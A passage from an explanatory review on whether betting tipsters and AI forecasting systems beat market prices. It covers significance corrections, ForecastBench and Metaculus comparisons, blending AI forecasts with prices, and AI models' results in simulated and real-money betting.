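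Tipsters can also abandon a bad record and start again. Someone who opens ten accounts and picks by tossing a coin has a 45% chance that at least one account wins 14 or more of its first 20 even-odds bets. They can then use that account to attract subscribers and delete the others. One of the three Nigerian tipsters moved to a new Telegram channel in February 2026, and the old one is now deleted or inaccessible. Makinde and colleagues had already downloaded its messages, including 1,178 bets on which the tipster lost 20.75% of the money staked. Anyone who began the same study a few months later would have missed those losses, though the tipster may have moved for unrelated reasons.

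Records can mislead even if nobody hides anything. On TennisInsight, 59% of tipsters posted fewer than 30 tips, and 16% were active on only one day. If people tend to stop after a bad start, the long records that remain will overstate the average tipster's skill.

Choosing the best record from a large group adds another bias, which researchers correct for by requiring stronger evidence. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tipsters tested, so for 1,000 tipsters it becomes 0.005%. A tipster with 500 bets at even odds would need a return of about 18% to pass, instead of about 9%. A tipster with a 2% edge would need about 41,000 bets. The next section applies the same correction to 527 AI entries.

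In Liam Williams's tennis data, 4% of members made a significant profit. That is about as many as luck alone would produce, since nearly 5% of tipsters who exactly break even would pass a test for profit at the 5% level. In the last year and a half of the data, five tipsters made significant profits of between 5.15% and 16.26%. The highest return had a p-value of 0.027, meaning that luck would produce a result at least that far from zero 2.7% of the time. Correcting for only 100 tipsters would require a p-value of 0.0005 or less. Williams notes that a bettor could have identified these five only in hindsight.

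The correction makes it hard for good tipsters to pass the test. A researcher can avoid it by choosing one tipster on past results and counting only later picks, because this tests only one person. Williams did something similar. He kept the tipsters whose past profit or hit rate was statistically significant, trained several statistical methods to find patterns in their tips, and bet on later matches. The best of the standard methods returned 0.15%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

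### A Norwegian expert who beat random picks

The best test of a single expert began with a complaint from the tipster Lars Dybwad. Steinkopf and colleagues had reported that nine Norwegian experts earned no more than random bets. Dybwad objected that some experts did far better, that the study's coupons came from a contest that encouraged risky combinations, and that researchers should look at daily tips on single matches.

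*Oddstipping* (Mentzoni and Hanss, 2014) did this with Dybwad's own tips. It calculated the result of betting 100 kroner with Norsk Tipping on each of the 724 tips, mostly on football, that he published on a national newspaper's website from January 2012 to June 2013. The average profit was 5.15 kroner per bet, with a standard deviation of 111.83.

Mentzoni and Hanss compared Dybwad's return with Norsk Tipping's payback rate and with breaking even. Norsk Tipping said that it paid back between 80% and 90% of stakes, and they used 90%, which was harder to beat. Dybwad did significantly better than the 10-kroner loss per bet that this rate implies, but not significantly better than breaking even. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.01 kroner per bet to a profit of 13.30. The published p-value of 0.11 for the break-even test is one-sided, so it counts only unexpectedly high returns,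 and a two-sided test would give about 0.22. If Dybwad's true return was 5.15%, he would have needed about 1,800 tips to pass the break-even test.

Selection is less of a problem here than it looks. Mentzoni and Hanss chose Dybwad because of his criticism, which appeared in January 2012, and nearly all the tips came afterwards. His advantage over the 10-krone loss would still be statistically significant after a correction for 100 experts, but his profit would not be. Even with nine experts who each broke even in the long run, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did as well as he did.

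The benchmark is a bigger weakness. It is a 10-krone loss, which is what a bettor would expect from random picks at Norsk Tipping and is the easiest standard in the table above. Mentzoni and Hanss did not compare the odds with those of other bookmakers. If Norsk Tipping offered 2.25 on a team and everyone else offered 2.10, a reader with an odds comparison site could have found the same bet. Dybwad's tips could therefore have been valuable to Norsk Tipping's customers without containing any information that wasn't already reflected in the wider market's odds. The study is good evidence that he beat random betting but weak evidence that he beat the market.

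### Audits of services that charge for picks

There is much less research on paid tipsters. The most careful audit, *Can forecasters forecast successfully?* (Vaughan Williams, 2000), studied five British racing services in 1995. According to Kendall, four sold subscriptions and one charged through a premium-rate phone line. All five had ranked among the top services in an industry database. Vaughan Williams followed each service for a few months after choosing it, and up to six in some cases, which correctly kept its earlier results out of the test.

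All five made a profit before tax, and their most strongly recommended tips did best. None of the profits was statistically significant, and customers would have needed high stakes to cover the fees.

A service would have needed a very high return to pass a significance test in that time. If it sent 500 tips at average odds of 5.00, for example, the standard error would be about 9 points, so it would need a return of at least 17.5%. The five results are more persuasive together, because five services that only broke even on average would all make a profit at most about 3% of the time. This is modest evidence that the best services of 1995 found some mispriced horses. But customers may not have been able to get the advised prices, and betting exchanges and online bookmakers have since made the market much more competitive.

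Claims in advertisements deserve less trust. Isiris Racing Services, a British tipster, advertised 50 winners from 55 bets. It said it had "proofed" its bets, meaning it had sent them to a third party, the Racing Post, before the event. When challenged, it supplied a spreadsheet with the stake, price and result of each bet. The ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, upheld the complaint that the claim of 50 winners was misleading.

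Comparable audits of American touts are hard to find, and much of the evidence consists of their own claims and what professionals say about them. FlowingData's *odds against a sports betting king* (2025) quotes an article saying that the 70% win rate claimed by Mazi, a betting personality, doesn't fit real-world odds. At the standard American price of $11 to win $10, a 70% win rate would mean an average profit of about 34% of the amount staked. Someone who started with $1,000 and staked 5% of their money on each bet would typically have about $2.6 million after 500 bets.

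The professional gamblers and oddsmakers in the article say that if Mazi won that often, most of the bookmakers he uses would refuse his bets. Kyrollos thinks that a bettor who constantly shows off big tickets is "fundamentally a loser". This is informed opinion about one person, and it is weak evidence about less flamboyant services that may have a real edge and good reasons to keep quiet about it.

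## Do AI forecasts add anything to the market price?

AI forecasters are easier to audit than touts because researchers can store each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, but people still disagree about the results. Some researchers and companies think the leading AI systems now forecast as well as the best humans. Sceptics reply that most of these systems only repeat a market price they had access to. Others think AI forecasts are most useful when combined with the price. Each view may be right about some systems, and a system that copies an accurate price will look skilled without adding any information to it.

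### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so AI systems can't have seen the answers in their training data, as Epoch AI points out. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Only the market questions can show whether an AI system adds anything to a price.

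Polymarket's prices come from people betting real money, but Manifold's come from bets with play money, and the other two sites' "prices" are their members' combined forecasts. Many of these prices are therefore probably easier to beat than a bookmaker's closing odds.

Each market question shows forecasters the market price from the day the institute compiled the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. The institute scores a forecast by taking its squared error and subtracting the squared error of the market price on the due date. If the market price that day is 70%, an AI system forecasts 80%, and the event happens, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.04, so the system scores −0.05. A negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price.

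The institute averages these differences, adds back the market's average Brier score over all the questions (0.0769 in August 2026) and converts the result to a scale it calls the Brier Index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On this scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

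### Do the best systems match the best humans?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares the leading AI systems with the median superforecaster. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several AI models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

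The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the sample may be too small to detect a real difference. The superforecasters gave their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026.

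Cassi also became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this matters because AI systems have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of data, while market questions often require judgement about one-off events. In an earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had projected that AI systems would match the superforecasters on market questions in August 2026.

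Newer human forecasts support the same conclusion. The forecasting website Metaculus has a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions. The professionals can discuss their forecasts with one another, but the bots can't see them. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A negative score means the professionals did better.

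| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 to a probability about 0.3% lower. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so the two teams performed practically the same. Individual professionals still took the top four places in a joint ranking, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

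Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), they held five of the top ten places in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that AI models couldn't compete with the best humans. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further, saying that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance". There is good evidence that the best specialised systems equal top humans, but weaker evidence that AI forecasters beat them.

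Neither result shows whether AI systems add anything to the market price. Metaculus compares bots with people, not with a market, and the superforecasters on ForecastBench could also see the price.

### What a copy of the price would score

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a forecaster would do on ForecastBench by submitting the price and nothing else.

A forecaster who submitted the price on the due date would have the same error as the market on every question, so the average difference would be zero and the index would be 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.26. But the price that forecasters see is ten days older and slightly less accurate. On the 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference to 0.0769 gives about 0.0845, so anyone who copied the price in the question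 would get an index of about 70.93.

Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored 70.93 or less. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

Some entries will score better or worse than the market price by luck, so Dominus also ran a significance test on the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. The test repeatedly drew random samples from each entry's questions to see how much the entry's average score could vary. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came close to being significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction.

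The figure of 442 is weaker evidence against AI forecasts than it seems. Dominus describes these entries as worse than the price they were given, but the test uses the leaderboard's adjusted scores, which measure errors against a newer price. An entry that copied the price it was given could therefore fail the test. Many of the 527 entries are also probably ordinary AI models that the institute ran itself, some of them from 2023 and 2024, so the count is better evidence about the typical entry than about the best ones.

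Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters are fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which drew attention by topping a leaderboard of hundreds of entries, largely on the questions used in the analysis. Among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the price, luck alone would put about two as far ahead of it as Cassi and the superforecasters were. As with a tipster who has the best record on a website, only results on new questions can show how much of Cassi's lead is skill.

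The index is also a poor guide to progress over time. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August, although none of their forecasts had changed. New questions had raised the market's average Brier score, which the formula adds to everyone's result.

### How much of the score comes from the price

The institute runs many ordinary AI models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Comparing the two runs shows how much the models depend on the price.

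| Forecast | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| AI models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| AI models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price itself | 70.9 | 0.085 |

Without the market price, the typical model did hardly better than always forecasting 50%. Having the price improved the forecasts in 29 of 30 runs, but the models still did worse than if they had repeated it unchanged.

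Some systems' forecasts stay very close to the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. One anonymous entry among the top 30 had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price.

A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. About half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and on those any competent forecaster will agree with the market. The superforecasters also used the price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

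Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, also found that models can predict little without outside information. They gave six Claude and Qwen models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored 0.216. Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Serious forecasting systems also give models outside information, which this study did not.

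Searching for news makes a large difference. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research each question independently, deciding what to look up next as they go. Another agent looks for disagreements between them, runs further searches to resolve them and revises the forecast if it is confident. A formula then moves the probability away from 50%, because AI models tend to give forecasts that are too close to it. The researchers tested how much search and the market price each contributed on 76 ForecastBench market questions.

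| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI model alone | 0.116 |
| AI model with the price | 0.103 |
| The price alone | 0.096 |
| AI model with search | 0.085 |
| AI model with search and the price | 0.075 |

An AI model without search made the price less accurate, as on the full benchmark. With search, it beat the price without seeing it. The sample is small, and because the questions had already resolved, some answers may have leaked through the search results. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of results contained such leaks and that removing suspicious ones barely changed the scores. On this evidence, the criticism that AI systems only repeat the price fits models that do little research of their own.

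### Testing for added information

Forecasts that score worse than the market price can still contain information the price lacks, as the tipsters' case showed. Subtracting the market's error from each forecaster's score doesn't reveal such information. If all forecasters answer the same questions, it lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Vaticinus Research (2026) instead used a version of the encompassing test in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. It fitted one model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the AI forecast, then measured how much more probability the second gave to the actual outcomes. The gain is in nats, the unit for differences in natural logarithms. A gain of 0.01 nats is equivalent to raising the probability of the actual outcome by about 1%, for example from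 60% to 60.6%.

Even a useless forecast improves the fit a little, because the second model has one more adjustable number. On average this false gain is 1/(2N) nats for N questions, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus subtracted it from every result.

The data covered 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026 and about 371,000 forecasts by ordinary AI models, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series. These models added an average of 0.0012 nats, which would raise a 60% probability to about 60.07%. Newer models added no more than older ones. The superforecasters added 0.091 nats, which would raise 60% to almost 66%.

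The result for the models is strong because it rests on many rounds, and Vaticinus confirmed it in one round by fitting the regressions on half the questions and scoring them on the other half. The result for the humans is much weaker because it comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round. The market also did unusually badly on those questions, with a Brier score of 0.131 against 0.069 on the full set of 256, so a good forecaster had more to add than usual. AI models added nothing on the same 56 questions, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap between them and the superforecasters, 0.004 to 0.177 nats, almost includes zero. Vaticinus also acknowledges that part of the human gain may come from correcting known biases in prices.

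Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, so it may benefit if customers believe that ordinary AI models have nothing to offer. But its data are public, and its findings about ordinary models agree with Dominus's. Outside teams entered systems that often do their own research, and these added 0.0040 nats on average, significantly more than the ordinary models. That advantage disappears when the best round is left out, so Vaticinus calls it a hypothesis that research matters more than model size. The AIA Forecaster's gains from search support this hypothesis.

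### Blending AI forecasts with the price

Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecast and the market price in a weighted average, and looked for the weights that would predict best. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to one. The researchers tested the average on two sets of questions.

| Questions | Price alone | AI alone | Weight on AI (95% interval) | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
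| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |
| 1,610 questions from liquid markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |

On ForecastBench, the AI system got nearly all the weight, and blending in the price made the forecast slightly worse. The system's forecasts probably reflected the price already, because it had the price as an input when it scored 0.075. Without the price, it scored a worse 0.085.

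The liquid markets are the more important test. They come from a popular prediction market and cover politics, economics and technology. The system was clearly less accurate than the price there, but its forecast still had about a third of the weight in the best blend of the two. If the price was 60% and the system's forecast was 90%, the best estimate would be about 70%. The blend improved on the price by 0.005, or about 4%.

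That improvement is less certain than it would be with 1,610 independent questions, because the researchers asked about each of 322 markets on five dates. The five questions about each market have the same outcome, so an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. Leaks are also a bigger problem here than in a simple comparison of accuracy. A search result that reveals the answer adds information that an old price lacks, so even a few leaks could raise the AI system's weight.

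A live test avoids leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on open markets without letting it see the prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 and the market scored 0.1111 (lower is better). The researchers say 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than always saying 50%.

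Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tried blending AI forecasts with market prices in a type of market that should suit language models. On the exchange Kalshi, people can bet on whether a company will use a particular word on its earnings call. They gave GPT-5.1 news articles and the transcript of the company's previous call, and asked it to forecast 856 of these markets a week before each call.

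| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with news and transcript | 0.1991 |
| The same, with the price added to the prompt | 0.1674 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and adjust it | 0.1470 |
| The price | 0.1402 |
| 70% price, 30% adjusted forecast | 0.1392 |

Telling the model to treat the price as a starting point made its forecasts much better, but they were still worse than the price. The blend beat the price by 0.001 and named the right outcome in 80.3% of markets, against 79.8% for the price, a difference of about four markets out of 856. The markets come from only 70 calls, and the researchers report no significance test, so this gain could easily be luck. Several of the researchers work at LinqAlpha, and one works at Kalshi, which runs the markets.

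The main evidence for blending AI forecasts with market prices is therefore the liquid-market result, which is promising but modest. Brown and Reade found something similar with amateur tipsters, whose picks also slightly improved an accurate price.

### Federal Reserve decisions and Good Judgment's objection

The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, for which market prices are very good forecasts. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper compared the system with the market and with superforecasters on decisions from November 2024 onwards, and took precautions against leaks. The system matched the market but did not beat it. One reason is that it drew on market prices itself, and its explanation before the April 2026 meeting described heavy reliance on trackers of those prices. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgement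 to see where the market was wrong.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market* quotes the Financial Times as finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024–2025. Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* quotes an earlier article that found the same for 2023, 2024 and part of 2025.

The Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year, and by the last week the market is often nearly certain of the outcome. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, the market price implied a chance of a cut in the low 90s, and the superforecasters put it at 100%. If the market price implies 92% and the cut happens, the market's squared error is 0.0064 and the superforecasters' is zero. Even if 92% were exactly right each time, someone who always rounded it up to 100% would have a 26% chance of being right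 on all 16 decisions and looking like the better forecaster. Three good years make luck a less likely explanation, but the record is still short.

Good Judgment uses the Fed result to criticize the parity report. Its main objection is that the institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. Those superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's superforecasters usually work in teams and revise often. It also says the institute has not examined whether the top systems merely aggregate market prices, and that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, don't resemble the problems its clients bring.

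The company has an interest in the answer because it sells what AI systems would replace. It says AI models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but that the sample is small. Its point about the old baseline is still sound, and the institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

It is less clear that the old baseline favours AI, because each forecaster's score on market questions depends on the price at the time. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, AI systems now face a harder test than the superforecasters did. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had led the bots "by a large margin". Results from the last two seasons no longer support this, even though the professionals made their forecasts recently and could discuss their views.

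The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would answer the objection most directly. It had not reported any results from that round by early December.

### How much room is left above the price

An AI system can only add information that the market price doesn't already reflect. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote on American football and film revenues. Prediction markets' errors were only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for football, and 6% smaller for films. Reeves thinks that once a forecaster has used the obvious facts, little of what remains may be predictable.

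Alexander replies on his blog that sport is a special case. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people wouldn't watch a contest with a certain winner. On sports questions, the market's Brier score was only 0.04 better than always forecasting 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals beat the same benchmark by 0.13.

These figures show that geopolitical events are easier to predict than matches, but not that political prices leave out more information. It is easy to predict whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, but the price already reflects that. Li and colleagues' results don't point to a clear advantage in politics either. The four Claude models scored between 0.195 and 0.208 on sport and between 0.165 and 0.219 on politics, with no more than 64 political questions for each model.

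Astral Codex Ten also estimates how much the best possible AI could improve on a strong market. For events that the market priced at 50% and that then happened, such an AI would have given an average probability between 54% and 62%. These estimates are closer to guesses than measurements because they rest on loose analogies, such as how much better chess programs are than human champions.

Even the low estimate requires more skill than it seems to. A well-calibrated forecaster who assigns the actual outcome a 54% probability on average must separate the 50% questions into some that happen 64% of the time and others that happen 36% of the time (0.64² + 0.36² is about 0.54). That would lower the Brier score on those questions from 0.25 to 0.23, and the high estimate would lower it to 0.19.

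Measured gains are much smaller.

| What was added to the price | Price alone | Price with the forecast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur tips on sport (Brown and Reade) | 0.20506 | 0.20500 | 0.00006 |
| GPT-5.1 on companies' choice of words (Kim and colleagues) | 0.1402 | 0.1392 | 0.0010 |
| AIA Forecaster on politics, economics and technology (Alur and colleagues) | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.005 |

The pattern fits the idea that sports prices are the hardest to improve on, but the rows also differ in who made the forecasts and how good the price was. A fair comparison would test one AI system on sports and political markets with similar amounts of money at stake.

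Within any subject, forecasters have the most room to improve on the market when its price is near 50%. An accurate price of 97% has an expected Brier score of 0.029, so even perfect foresight could lower the score by only that much on average, compared with 0.25 at a price of 50%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their markets when GPT-5.1 started from the price and made its own forecast. The model ended up on the opposite side of 50% from the market 70 times. It was closer to the truth in 22 of the 38 cases where the market's probability was between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of the 32 cases outside that range.

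## What happened when AI systems placed bets

An AI system whose forecasts are slightly more accurate than the market price can still lose money betting on them. Besides forecasting, a bettor has to decide which prices are worth betting at despite the margin, how much to stake on each bet, and what to do after a run of losses. One oversized bet can wipe out the gains from a hundred good ones, whereas one bad answer in a hundred barely changes the average score in a forecasting test.

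### How much to stake

The Kelly criterion gives the share of the bankroll (the money set aside for betting) to put on each bet:

share = (probability × odds − 1) / (odds − 1)

The numerator is the edge, the average profit per €1 staked. The denominator is the net odds, the profit on a winning €1 bet. Suppose a bettor with €1,000 believes an outcome has a 50% chance and finds odds of 2.10. The edge is 0.05 and the net odds are 1.10, so the rule gives a stake of 4.5% of the bankroll, or €45.

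The formula assumes the bettor's probability is right. The table shows what happens over 100 such bets if the true chance is 50%, exactly half win, and the bettor recalculates the stake each time.

| Bettor's estimate | Share staked | Bankroll after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, full Kelly stake | 4.5% | €1,120 |
| 55%, full Kelly stake | 14.1% | €678 |
| 55%, a quarter of the Kelly stake | 3.5% | €1,114 |

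The bettor who overestimates the chance of winning by five percentage points loses a third of the money, even though every bet is worth making. Cautious bettors therefore stake only a fraction of what the formula recommends.

### A simulated Premier League season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do all this without help. Each model bet through the 2023–24 Premier League season five times, one matchday at a time, with a starting bankroll scaled to £100,000. Before each of the 120 matchdays, the model received the fixtures and the closing odds, which had a margin of about 5.3%. It could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, which could be as small as a penny.

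The AI models had Premier League results since 1993, odds since 2002, and player statistics for the major European leagues since 2008. They received new results after each matchday. They had no internet access. They wrote their own code to build forecasting models and choose bets.

| Model | Average change in bankroll | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets | Score on expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
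| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 12.7% |

Every model lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six went bankrupt. The losses are changes in the bankroll, so they depend on how much each model bet as well as on how well it chose. A careful bettor who picked at random and staked about 1.4% of the bankroll on each of 115 bets would also expect to lose about 8%, so GPT-5.4 may have done no worse than that. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the odds and switched to penny bets.

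The other losses came from both poor forecasts and poor staking. On the bets they placed, all five models gave less accurate probabilities than the odds did. In seven runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it when betting. One of these, a Kimi K2.5 run, ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of its bankroll, on Burnley against Luton. Luton had no Premier League matches in the data, and no model found a general way to handle newly promoted teams. One GLM-5 run noticed the problem and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but kept betting on the other two promoted clubs.

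Results over one season are noisy, so the researchers also scored the models' methods. Experts who had worked at quantitative betting funds helped write a 52-point rubric. Its criteria include staking a fraction of the Kelly amount, updating team strengths over time and correcting for testing many strategies. No model scored more than 26.5%. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 the rubric, its score rose to 55% and its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%. Giving the model more than 30 research papers on football betting did not help.

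Humans and a simpler method did better than most of the AI models. A Dixon–Coles model, a 1997 method that rates each team's attack and defence from past goals, lost 15.4%, while three of the five AI models lost more. An AI researcher who was new to betting and had a week to prepare lost 4.3%. A person with two years' experience of football modelling, also with a week, made 5.1%. That profit came from only 39 bets, which had a 38% chance of losing money overall by that person's own probabilities.

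*KellyBench* is a hard test because closing odds can reflect that day's team sheets, which the models didn't have, and the Premier League is one of the most efficient betting markets. But the companies trained the models after the season had finished. GPT-5.4 even recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, though it still followed its statistical model. Using such memories would have raised the models' profits, so it can't explain their losses.

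### Betting on the 2026 World Cup

AI models could not have memorized the results of the 2026 World Cup, because they made their forecasts before the matches were played. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) describe WC2026-Agents, a benchmark in which four AI assistants researched each of the 104 matches about a day ahead. Each assistant gave probabilities for a win, draw and loss, and could stake up to $100 of virtual money. The benchmark's Brier score adds up the squared errors on all three results, so giving each result a one-third chance would score 0.667.

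| Forecaster | Correct results | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% |
| Betting odds | 68.3% | 0.4688 | | | |
| $100 on every favourite | | | 104 | $10,400 | +10.0% |

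No model had a better Brier score than the odds. The models' probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the odds, and all four models rated the same result most likely in 92% of matches.

Three of the four AI systems made a profit, but betting $100 on every favourite was also profitable, returning 10%. In this tournament, favourites won more often than their odds implied, and Grok backed them in about 95% of its bets. Even the 10% return from backing every favourite is weak evidence that the strategy would stay profitable, since luck could easily move the return on 104 such bets by eight percentage points either way.

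Claude's loss is just as hard to interpret. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the favourite 58% of the time, and those bets lost 24%. There were about 42 of them, mostly at long odds, and a bettor who breaks even in the long run could easily lose that much on so few. The test was also slightly easier than it looks, because most of the odds were one bookmaker's opening odds and the models could use news that had come out since.

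Another test, *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), seems more favourable to AI. It compared 13 AI systems with a bookmaker, a prediction market and a group of football fans.

| Forecaster | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Best AI system (Claude Opus 4.7 with web search) | 70.7% |
| Most common pick among the fans | 69.7% |
| BetVictor's favourite | 68.3% |
| Polymarket's favourite | 65.4% |

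Over 104 matches, the AI system's lead over BetVictor would be two or three matches. BetVictor's lead over Polymarket is larger, though both are markets pricing the same events. The researchers warn that the rows don't cover exactly the same matches or the same moment before kick-off. The AI system also had the best record of 13, so luck may have inflated its result, as it can for a tipster picked from the top of a league table.

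*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a similarly named study, gave six models detailed notes on both teams, a bookmaker's handicap and web search before every match. The models got 63.9% of results right on average, slightly below the 64.4% from backing the bookmaker's favourite. Taking a majority vote added almost nothing because the models agreed so often. Each model predicted between 8 and 14 draws, but 27 matches were drawn.

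These models could all see odds, and copying the odds would give results close to the market's. Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026), in *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, told their AI agents not to look at odds or other people's predictions. For each of the last 56 matches, the agents named the three scores they thought most likely. An agent that concentrated on team news included the actual score 23 times, as often as the betting market. But the market's most likely score was right 11 times, compared with 7 times for the agent's. The agents were told to avoid odds but not blocked from seeing them, and news reports often reflect the odds. Still, the study suggests that a model can get fairly close to the market through its own research.

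### Trading with real money

Virtual bets always go through at the listed price. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a list of its holdings. It could search the web, keep notes and trade without human approval, but could not put more than 15% of its account into one market. From February 9, the models also traded on Polymarket.

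| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Change in Kalshi account | Change in Polymarket account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0% (no trades) |

All six AI systems lost heavily on Kalshi. The Grok 4.20 account was up 15.5% on February 6, a record a tipster could have used to sell subscriptions, but a month later it was down 20%.

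Trading costs probably explain part of the losses. Zhang and colleagues say that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys a 50-cent contract and sells it at about the same price before the event also pays Kalshi's 1.75-cent fee twice. With a 3-cent gap, the two trades cost 6.5 cents in total, or 13% of the stake, so frequent trading is expensive even for a good forecaster.

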